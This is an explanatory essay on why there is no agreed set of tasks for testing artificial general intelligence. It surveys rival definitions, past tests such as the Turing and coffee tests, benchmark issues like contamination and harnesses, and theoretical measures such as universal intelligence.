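# Why There Is No Agreed Set of AGI Tasks, and the Case for Open, Dynamic, Multimodal Benchmarks

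## What would an agreed set of AGI tasks be, and who wants one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess. The term caught on around the turn of the century. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the computer scientists who used it wanted to get back to building broadly capable machines, after years in which colleagues had concentrated on single tasks such as games. Several large companies have since made AGI their declared goal. Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, but no benchmark or group of benchmarks is accepted as a test of whether a system is AGI.

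When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, years before Astra. Ben Goertzel, who helped make the term popular, had been using Astra and told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

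These people had much the same evidence. The result that drew most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, on which Astra scored 99.9% in one of two test set-ups. Yet ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) complained that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The disagreement was partly about what Astra could do, but much of it was about what would count as AGI.

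### Three definitions and the tests they imply

In its charter of 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test in the spirit of that sentence would start from jobs. The tester would list the work that people do for pay, weight each piece by its worth, and check whether the system beat the workers on more than half of the total. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested something close to this, which Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe in *Pathways to AGI*. An employer takes on an AI agent for a job without knowing that it is an AI, and the threshold is success in half of all jobs, weighted by money. (Mann applies it to "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.)

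Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in comments to Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. Such a test would count care work in a nursing home but not the same work done for one's own father. The word "most" is also ambiguous. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the charter to require that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, but "most" could literally mean 51%.

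Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI by people's cognitive abilities rather than by what they are paid to do. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically ...". His test has two stages. The system must first match human performance on a broad range of cognitive tests. People then deliberately search for something that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they find nothing, Legg would conclude that AGI is probably here. In the later version that The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises, the searchers get months and full access to every detail of the system.

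Legg adds the second stage because he thinks no list of what people can do will ever be complete. That is sensible, but it means the verdict depends partly on how hard the searchers try and how clever they are. Walsh's bet of his hat is about this second stage.

The third definition comes from François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles. He argued in 2019 that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how skilled it already is, because a developer with enough data and tuning can make a system skilled at almost any task. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. Testing for this means giving the system tasks that are new to it and measuring how much experience it needs. Astra did well on this measure, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the game levels.

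Someone still has to decide which experience counts. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves inside the game but not the training that came before. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. If that training counts, Astra looks like a slow learner.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. One that has learned the practice of every existing profession but can't pick up a new one might satisfy the charter but would fail Chollet's test. A quick learner that starts out knowing nothing about accountancy or law would pass Chollet's test but, at least at first, not satisfy the charter.

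### Some vocabulary

A *task* is a situation to act in and a rule for scoring the result. For example, one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game is a task, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a typical person. A *task suite* is a fixed collection of tasks that every system faces under the same conditions.

Any suite is a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. A *task distribution* sets how likely each possible task is to enter the sample, and so how much it counts. Among the scores that AGI Society collected for Astra are 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer chores. Astra would average about 95% on a suite with nine of these maths problems for every chore, but about 75% if the ratio were reversed.

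The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, including its memory, tools, prompts and limits. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. It reached 99.9% at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, and at that setting it scored 54.8% in the standard harness.

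A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on the day of Astra's release. His claim was reasonable for the result with the richer harness, but a score of 62.7% still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

*Contamination* means that test tasks, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data. If a model was trained on last year's bar exam and its answers, its mark on that exam is weak evidence of its grasp of law. Mitchell argued in Scientific American that standardised exams cannot distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that can reason flexibly. The usual defence is a *held-out set* of test tasks that the organisers keep from developers. The first ARC benchmark had one, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the two people who tried those private tasks scored 97%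 and 98%.

### What would make a suite canonical

A suite of tasks is *canonical* if the field accepts it as the test of AGI. For that, people must agree on the tasks, their weights, the testing conditions and the pass mark. Levels of AGI, a scale that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, sets a fairly clear pass mark for its "competent" grade, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult. But the scale does not specify the tasks, as Scientific American pointed out, or how many a system must manage before it counts as general.

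The pass mark is hard to set because "human level" could mean the best person at each task, the average person, or someone picked at random. Fletcher and Khan note that the companies' definitions allow all three. Todd argues that the standard should be specialists, since nobody hires a random member of the public to do most jobs.

Engineers have made some progress on common test conditions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Lassiter and Bent (2026) discuss in *Defining AI Agents*, runs nine existing benchmarks through one shared harness, so differences in the surrounding software affect scores less. It also tracks cost and checks the logs for shortcuts. The leaderboard shows that common conditions are feasible, though nobody offers it as a test of AGI.

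Measured against the four requirements, the three definitions leave a good deal blank.

| Definition | Tasks | Weights | Conditions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Economic value, with no stated way to measure it | High autonomy; otherwise open | Better than people at "most" of the work |
| Legg | Cognitive things people typically do | None given, though one clear gap is enough to fail | A broad suite, then a search for failures | Human performance throughout, and no gap found |
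| Chollet and ARC Prize | Any skill a person can acquire | None given | Tasks must be new to the system | As efficient a learner as a person |

Image recognition, by contrast, had a standard test for most of a decade. From 2010 to 2017, the organisers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran a yearly contest on it. In the best-known event, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none was right. Every test photograph counted equally. The organisers kept the test answers secret and limited how often a team could check its score. In 2015 they barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used extra accounts to get around the limit. So when a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton cut the error rate to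 15.3% in 2012, against 26.2% for the runner-up, researchers could see at once how large the advance was, and much of the field took up neural networks.

ImageNet's organisers could choose categories somewhat arbitrarily and needed no pass mark, two advantages that the author of an AGI suite lacks. More than a hundred of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds, which is unrepresentative of the visible world, but every program faced the same categories, so the contest still ranked them usefully. Programs eventually made fewer errors than a trained human labeller, who got about 5% wrong, but the contest had never set a score at which vision would count as solved. A claim of AGI is a claim to have crossed a threshold, so an odd choice of tasks can change whether a system qualifies.

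### Who wants a test, and for what

Microsoft and OpenAI have had the most money at stake in the definition of AGI. For years, a clause in their contract meant that Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause from 2019, when the only public definition was the sentence in OpenAI's charter. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement specified no tasks and defined AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison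 reads as the end of the clause.

Two rich companies with good reason to define AGI precisely had thus tried a profit figure, then a panel, and then stopped trying to define it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) notes that by September Brockman was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Courts may not be able to avoid the question, since Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two related models had already achieved a form of AGI. Fletcher and Khan also suspect that a contractual threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, so a contract needs a test that neither side can manipulate.

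Forecasters need an agreed set of AGI tasks to know who was right. Legg gives even odds that "minimal AGI", a system able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, will exist by 2028, but there is no agreed way to judge whether that forecast was right. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead prefers milestones such as the "Automated Coder", a system that could replace the whole software engineering staff of an AGI project. Todd also recommends using such milestones.

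Policymakers would use a test to decide which systems a rule covers. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI, and that the choice of definition could change which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do. Regulators would also want the result early, ideally before a system goes on sale.

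Researchers would use an agreed set of tasks to compare systems and to choose what to work on next, as they did with ImageNet. A graded score is more useful to them than a pass-or-fail result. Some want a "living" benchmark whose tasks keep changing, partly because a saturated test is of little use to them. Such a benchmark suits a laboratory better than a forecaster or a contract lawyer, who need the test they agreed to at the start to stay the same until the end.

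## Which tests and task lists have been proposed, and why did none become the standard?

In 1950, before the phrase "artificial intelligence" was coined, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a guessing game. Later proposals would test whether a machine can make coffee, take a university degree, earn a million dollars or build a model Ferrari. Machines have passed Turing's test, at least in short games, but that hasn't persuaded the field that they are AGI.

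### The Turing test

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants and has to work out which is which. In the first version, a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a computer in the man's place and a person in the woman's, and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The pass mark was therefore the success rate of a human impostor, which someone would have to measure. Most later experimenters have instead used 50%, so the machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

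For decades no program passed the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal for fooling half the judges in text or its gold medal for a harder version that went beyond text. In 2014 the organisers of a different event announced a pass by Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. But they had used the wrong pass mark, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and the organisers treated this forecast as his criterion. Goostman's persona also gave the chatbot an excuse for odd answers. In an exchange printed by MIT Technology Review, a questioner asked how many legs a millipede has, and it replied, "Just two, but Chernobyl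 mutants may have them up to five."

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do far better. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 five-minute games. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without the persona it won only 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a further round of 15-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 only 41% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, although the Finnish team had expected their language and culture to make imitation harder.

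Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They set no time limit, and their interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. They also ran Turing's original game, in which interrogators correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games. They conclude that claims that a machine has passed the test are premature, and suspect that the short time limits in other experiments helped the machines.

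The evidence for that suspicion is thin. In their data, game length made no significant difference to accuracy, though only one of 37 answers was wrong, which left little variation to explain. GPT-4-Turbo is also a much older model than GPT-5, and their prompt told it to answer in formal language. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a weaker model and a more formal prompt could easily account for the difference. Untimed games against a current model would be a better test.

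Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. The persona turned GPT-4.5's clear failure into a clear pass, though it can't have made the model more intelligent. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to images, with 72,191 trials across six tasks such as captioning pictures and estimating colours. These tasks cover more abilities but still measure how closely a machine resembles people.

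### Jobs, coffee, a degree and a million dollars

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". His proposal, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) preferred this test to its rivals in *What is AGI?* (2013) and sketched a way to run it. Someone would draw up a canonical list of economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

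The coffee test began with a 2007 remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) turned the remark into a protocol. The robot knocks at the door and explains itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots. It then finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues estimated that a 10-year-old could do this in most homes after a week's practice. They also thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat on, because the only economical way to pass it would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

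Predictions about which tasks would demonstrate AGI have a poor record. MIRI points out that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a good self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Google later built one using detailed road maps, a shortcut that MIRI's writer might not have thought of in the 1960s. A robotics company could similarly record thousands of kitchens and build a robot that makes excellent coffee but can't fold a shirt.

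Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This calls for a wider range of abilities over a longer time, but the range depends on the degree, and each result would take years.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. An AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within a few months by selling things online. It would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, with people stepping in only for a few legal approvals. Suleyman offered this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage short of AGI. The result is easy to check but depends partly on luck, so if a thousand copies of a system try, one may succeed by chance. Most people would also fail, which makes it an odd way to test whether a system matches human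 ability.

### Longer lists

The coffee test was one scenario in the 2012 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee. Other scenarios placed the system in a preschool or a high-school classroom, or had it learn video games that its developers had never seen. (ARC-AGI-3 is similar to the video-game scenario.) Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction, and wanted the tasks for each scenario to cover all of them. They suggested that a system which did well on tasks from half of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that at 90% its creators could say they were close to AGI.

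They worried most about the "big switch statement", in which a developer writes a separate narrow program for each task and adds a switch to select the right one. They hoped to discourage this by using broad families of tasks in settings that nobody had specified in advance. They also doubted that any competition could cover the whole roadmap, because its organisers would have to decide which tasks mattered most or came first. Researchers who build on logic would start with language and inference, whereas many roboticists would start with perception and movement.

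Goostman's supposed win made the search more urgent. About 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, and Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* reports that many of them wanted to retire the Turing test. According to Science's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2015), the organisers hoped to hold trial competitions by early 2016, and one of them, Manuela Veloso, said, "If we don't move fast, it won't happen."

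*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), a paper from IBM, proposed a contest for AI systems modelled on the Olympic decathlon. Its 21 candidate events included diagram understanding, planning and imagination. Software would generate fresh tests for each event and mark them. Results from large numbers of human volunteers would define four levels of skill, with a fifth for superhuman performance, and a formula would combine the levels into a total score. Adams, Banavar and Campbell conceded that it might be hard to agree on how much each event should count. Some events would also be hard to mark by machine. In "imagination", for instance, the system invents a scenario and scores higher for a richer one. The paper ended with a call for collaborators, but the I-athlon never became a regular contest.

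Forecasters needed something they could settle bets on. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote a question for the forecasting site Metaculus that requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it and the players can send images and sound;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions;
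- answer exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% right in each and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Critics object that a system could do all four tasks and be good at nothing else. Defenders reply that the rules require one unified system, which excludes a combination of four specialist systems. This only partly answers the objection, since a developer could still train one system with these four tasks in mind. Oddly, a system that outdid every living scientist but had never controlled a robot could fail because of the Ferrari task alone. The criteria also leave room for judgement, because Mantic's copy lets Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. In October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was October 2033. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows the question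 still open, with an estimate of September 2032.

| Proposal | Task | Pass mark | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test (Turing, 1950) | Pass for human in typed conversation | As convincing as a man posing as a woman; in practice, 50% | Passed in 5- and 15-minute games; conditions in dispute |
| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | Do the jobs people do for pay | A fraction of all jobs, with no fixed threshold | Never run as a whole |
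| Coffee test (Wozniak, 2007; protocol 2012) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Coffee to the householder's taste | No recognised pass |
| Robot college student (Goertzel, 2012) | Attend a university as people do | A degree | No recognised pass |
| Roadmap (Adams and colleagues, 2012) | Tasks from 14 areas of competence, in several scenarios | "Almost there" at 90% of the areas | Never completed as a test suite |
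| I-athlon (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) | A series of computer-generated events | Five levels per event; no threshold for AGI | Never a regular contest |
| Metaculus criteria (Barnett, 2020) | Conversation, model car, exams, programming | All four, by one system | Still open in March |
| Modern Turing test (Suleyman, 2023) | Run an online business | $100,000 turned into $1 million in a few months | No recognised pass |

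### Benchmarks with "AGI" or "general" in their names

AGIEval, which Wanjun Zhong and colleagues at Microsoft released in 2023, takes its questions from human exams, including the American SAT and law school admission test, and China's college entrance exam and qualifying exam for lawyers. GPT-4 scored 95% on the SAT maths questions that year. Exams are easy to mark and have human results for comparison, but contamination is a serious problem because past papers and their answers are widely available online.

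GAIA contains 466 questions for "general AI assistants". Each has a short answer that a program can check, but finding the answer may involve searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and reading a picture. Grégoire Mialon and colleagues introduced it in 2023, reporting that people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%. They argued that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions. On that view, a human-level score is necessary for AGI, but a good research assistant that can do little else could also achieve it.

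OpenAGI, which Yingqiang Ge and colleagues at Rutgers University published the same year, is more a research platform than an exam. A language model receives a task with several steps, such as sharpening a blurred photograph and then describing it, and chooses a specialised model for each step. This looks rather like the big switch statement that the 2012 roadmap was meant to discourage, but it may be less objectionable here because a language model that can plan new combinations of steps is itself somewhat general.

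### Why none of them became the standard

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, assessed many of these proposals against 12 criteria from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The most useful here are validity (whether the test detects general intelligence), informativeness (whether it gives a graded result), objectiveness and practicality. McPherson divided the proposals into tests with a specific task, such as making coffee, and benchmarks with many scored problems, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. The benchmarks did better on every criterion.

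Success at a single known task can't show general intelligence, because general intelligence includes adapting to situations nobody planned for. A specialised system may also pass in a way the test's author didn't foresee. Longer lists of tasks help, but once a list is public, developers can prepare for every item on it.

Some of the proposed tests are also hard to run. Temtsin and colleagues recruited 210 people to get 37 usable games of each type. A test that requires earning a degree takes years, and no one can rerun Suleyman's business test in the same market. Tests with human judges aren't always slow or expensive, however. About 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not?", producing more than 10 million conversations, but the game was less controlled, since chats lasted two minutes and some players pretended to be bots.

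A test is less objective whenever a judge decides the result, as in the coffee test, where it depends on how the coffee tastes to the judge. McPherson is too harsh about how informative the tests are, though. He faults all of them for giving only a pass or a fail, although he has just described Nilsson's measure as a percentage of jobs.

None of McPherson's 12 criteria concerns where to set the pass mark. ARC-AGI-3 does well on most of them, since it gives a numerical score and needs no human judges, but Astra's score of 99.9% didn't settle whether Astra is AGI.

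### When may the goalposts move?

In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard complained that a milestone loses its importance as soon as a machine reaches it. Chess had been a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, and "the achievement barely made the news", in a line that Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) picked out. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, argue that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They compare hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" to dogma. (Their own terms shift a little too. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".)

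The complaint is fair against a person who says a test would settle the matter and then, after a machine passes, says it doesn't. It is weaker against a whole field, because the people who once relied on chess as a test are mostly not the people now proposing the coffee test.

Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they added, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that there might be a trick to it, a method as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later, but as Adams and colleagues note, it couldn't apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was therefore legitimate, because the doubt had been raised before the match and the winning machine had the limitation that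 the test was supposed to rule out.

Much the same holds for the Turing test. Long before any machine passed, critics said that human judges are easy to fool and that the test relies too heavily on language. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, remarked that people who thought the test was misguided also tended to demand a broader one. Jones and Bergen's data on what interrogators talked about support the objection that judges are easy to fool. One can reasonably accept that GPT-4.5 passed and still deny that passing showed general intelligence.

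The claim that a machine didn't really pass because the games were too short is harder to defend if the critic won't say how long they should be. Temtsin and colleagues recommend at least 44 minutes per game. Anyone who revises a test should likewise commit to a new pass mark and explain what the old test missed. Revisions can also make a test easier. The organisers who declared Goostman a success had in effect lowered the standard from matching a human impostor to fooling 30% of the judges.

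Researchers can replace a benchmark when they learn that it measures the wrong thing, as long as they still acknowledge the old result, but forecasters have to stick to a question's original wording. If a single system assembles the model Ferrari and meets the other three conditions, the Metaculus question should resolve, even if by then no one believes that the list measures AGI.

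## Could any list of tasks be the right one in principle?

Each test in the previous section reflects somebody's idea of which tasks matter, so a critic can always ask why a system should have to build a model Ferrari rather than bath a baby. If a test covered every possible task, or sampled fairly from all of them, nobody would have to defend a personal selection. The tester would still have to decide how much each task counts, and the obvious neutral choice is to count them all equally.

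### Counting every task equally

Suppose the sky is either blue or green each day, and a forecaster sees Monday's sky and has to predict Tuesday's. There are four possible histories, one for each function from the two days to the two colours. Here is how three simple forecasting rules would do.

| Monday, then Tuesday | "Same as Monday" | "Opposite of Monday" | "Always blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | Right | Wrong | Right |
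| Blue, green | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Green, blue | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Green, green | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule is right in two histories out of four. So is any other rule, because its prediction after a blue Monday is right in one history and wrong in another, and the same is true after a green Monday. If all four histories count equally, no forecaster can do better than chance.

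This is a miniature version of the "no free lunch" theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states one for programs that learn to sort things into classes. Averaged equally over every possible labelling, every such program gets half of the unseen cases wrong if there are two labels, and 90% wrong if there are ten. Similar theorems apply to programs that search for the best solution to a problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of a program looking for the lowest point in a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, heading downhill works no better than heading uphill.

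A test that counted all such problems equally would therefore give GPT-6 Astra the same score as a program that guesses at random. But there is no good reason to count them equally. Lattimore and Hutter point out that equal weighting would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Suppose instead that each of the two steady histories in the table gets 40% of the weight and each of the two changing ones gets 10%. "Same as Monday" then scores 80%, "always blue" 50% and "opposite of Monday" 20%. Swapping the weights would reverse the ranking.

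The no-free-lunch theorems don't prove that general intelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Wolpert, who co-wrote the original theorems, stresses that they don't recommend giving all problems equal weight. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average, and conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world learning problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are suited to it. A system could therefore do well on every task anyone will ever give it and still do no better than chance when averaged over all conceivable tasks.

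An AI system that could choose among many algorithms would still be subject to the theorems, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests otherwise. Wolpert makes this point about researchers who pick whichever program did best on data it hadn't seen. Over all possible problems, they would do just as well to pick the worst. Everyone rightly prefers the best, but that preference relies on an assumption about the problems they will face, which nobody has managed to state precisely. Contests with hidden test data rely on the same assumption.

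So a test needs unequal weights, and the question is whether there is a neutral way to set them.

### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

Legg now defines AGI by what people can typically do, but he once worked on a measure that didn't mention people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent takes actions, and the environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. With a little ingenuity one can describe almost any game, exam or job in this way. The agent's universal intelligence is then:

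Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which amounts to a rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that sets the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
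- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not have used equal weights, because E is infinite and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person would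 not choose it.

The measure handles some cases that troubled earlier testers. Deep Blue would earn little reward outside chess, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple trial-and-error learner, which only keeps a table of what worked before, would score higher. They also consider their measure less biased than IQ tests, which cover the abilities that people happen to value, because it is based on computation, which is not the product of any one culture or species.

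No computer can calculate the score. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those might run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure is a definition, not a practical test. They suggest that a tester could estimate the score by generating programs at random and trying the agent in the environments those programs describe. In practice, even universal intelligence would therefore be measured with a finite list of tasks, although a rule rather than a committee would choose them.

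Such a list would be strange. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An accurate description of a law firm or a kitchen would surely take far more than 100 bits, so an agent could fail completely in both and lose almost none of its score. That is hard to reconcile with what anyone means by AGI.

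### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a "reference machine", which is in effect a programming language, before K(μ) has a definite value.

Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, so theorists often treat the choice of language as a detail. That is fair for some purposes, such as predicting a sequence of symbols, where a different language leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes. But in the intelligence score each extra bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine could alter which of two agents scores higher,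 but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as testers kept to simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015) give an extreme example of how this can go wrong in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They imagine an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always zero. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. All other environments keep some weight, so the machine still meets the formal requirements. Yet every agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first action in that one environment.

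One can therefore make any particular agent score badly by finding out its first move and making that move lead to a permanent loss of reward. This works even for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes, because every departure from what that agent would do is punished. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

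Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to derive a set of weights over machines from how easily the machines can imitate one another. He found that no such weights exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Requiring short translators may not help much either, because the rigged example keeps the original weights at a thousandth of their former size, which takes only about ten bits.

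Leike and Hutter's result is about the worst choice of machine. They did not show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how two actual AI systems rank, and perhaps it rarely would. Still, a company whose system came second could propose another machine, and nothing in the theory would prove it wrong. So even the simplicity measure, the best hope for avoiding a choice of weights, requires someone to choose them.

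### AGI relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition. On this view, calling a system AGI makes sense only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tool use. A system counts as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The simplest is breadth, which requires the system to reach a given score on a randomly chosen task with, say, 90% probability. Others concern transfer between tasks, robustness, autonomy and the use of tools.

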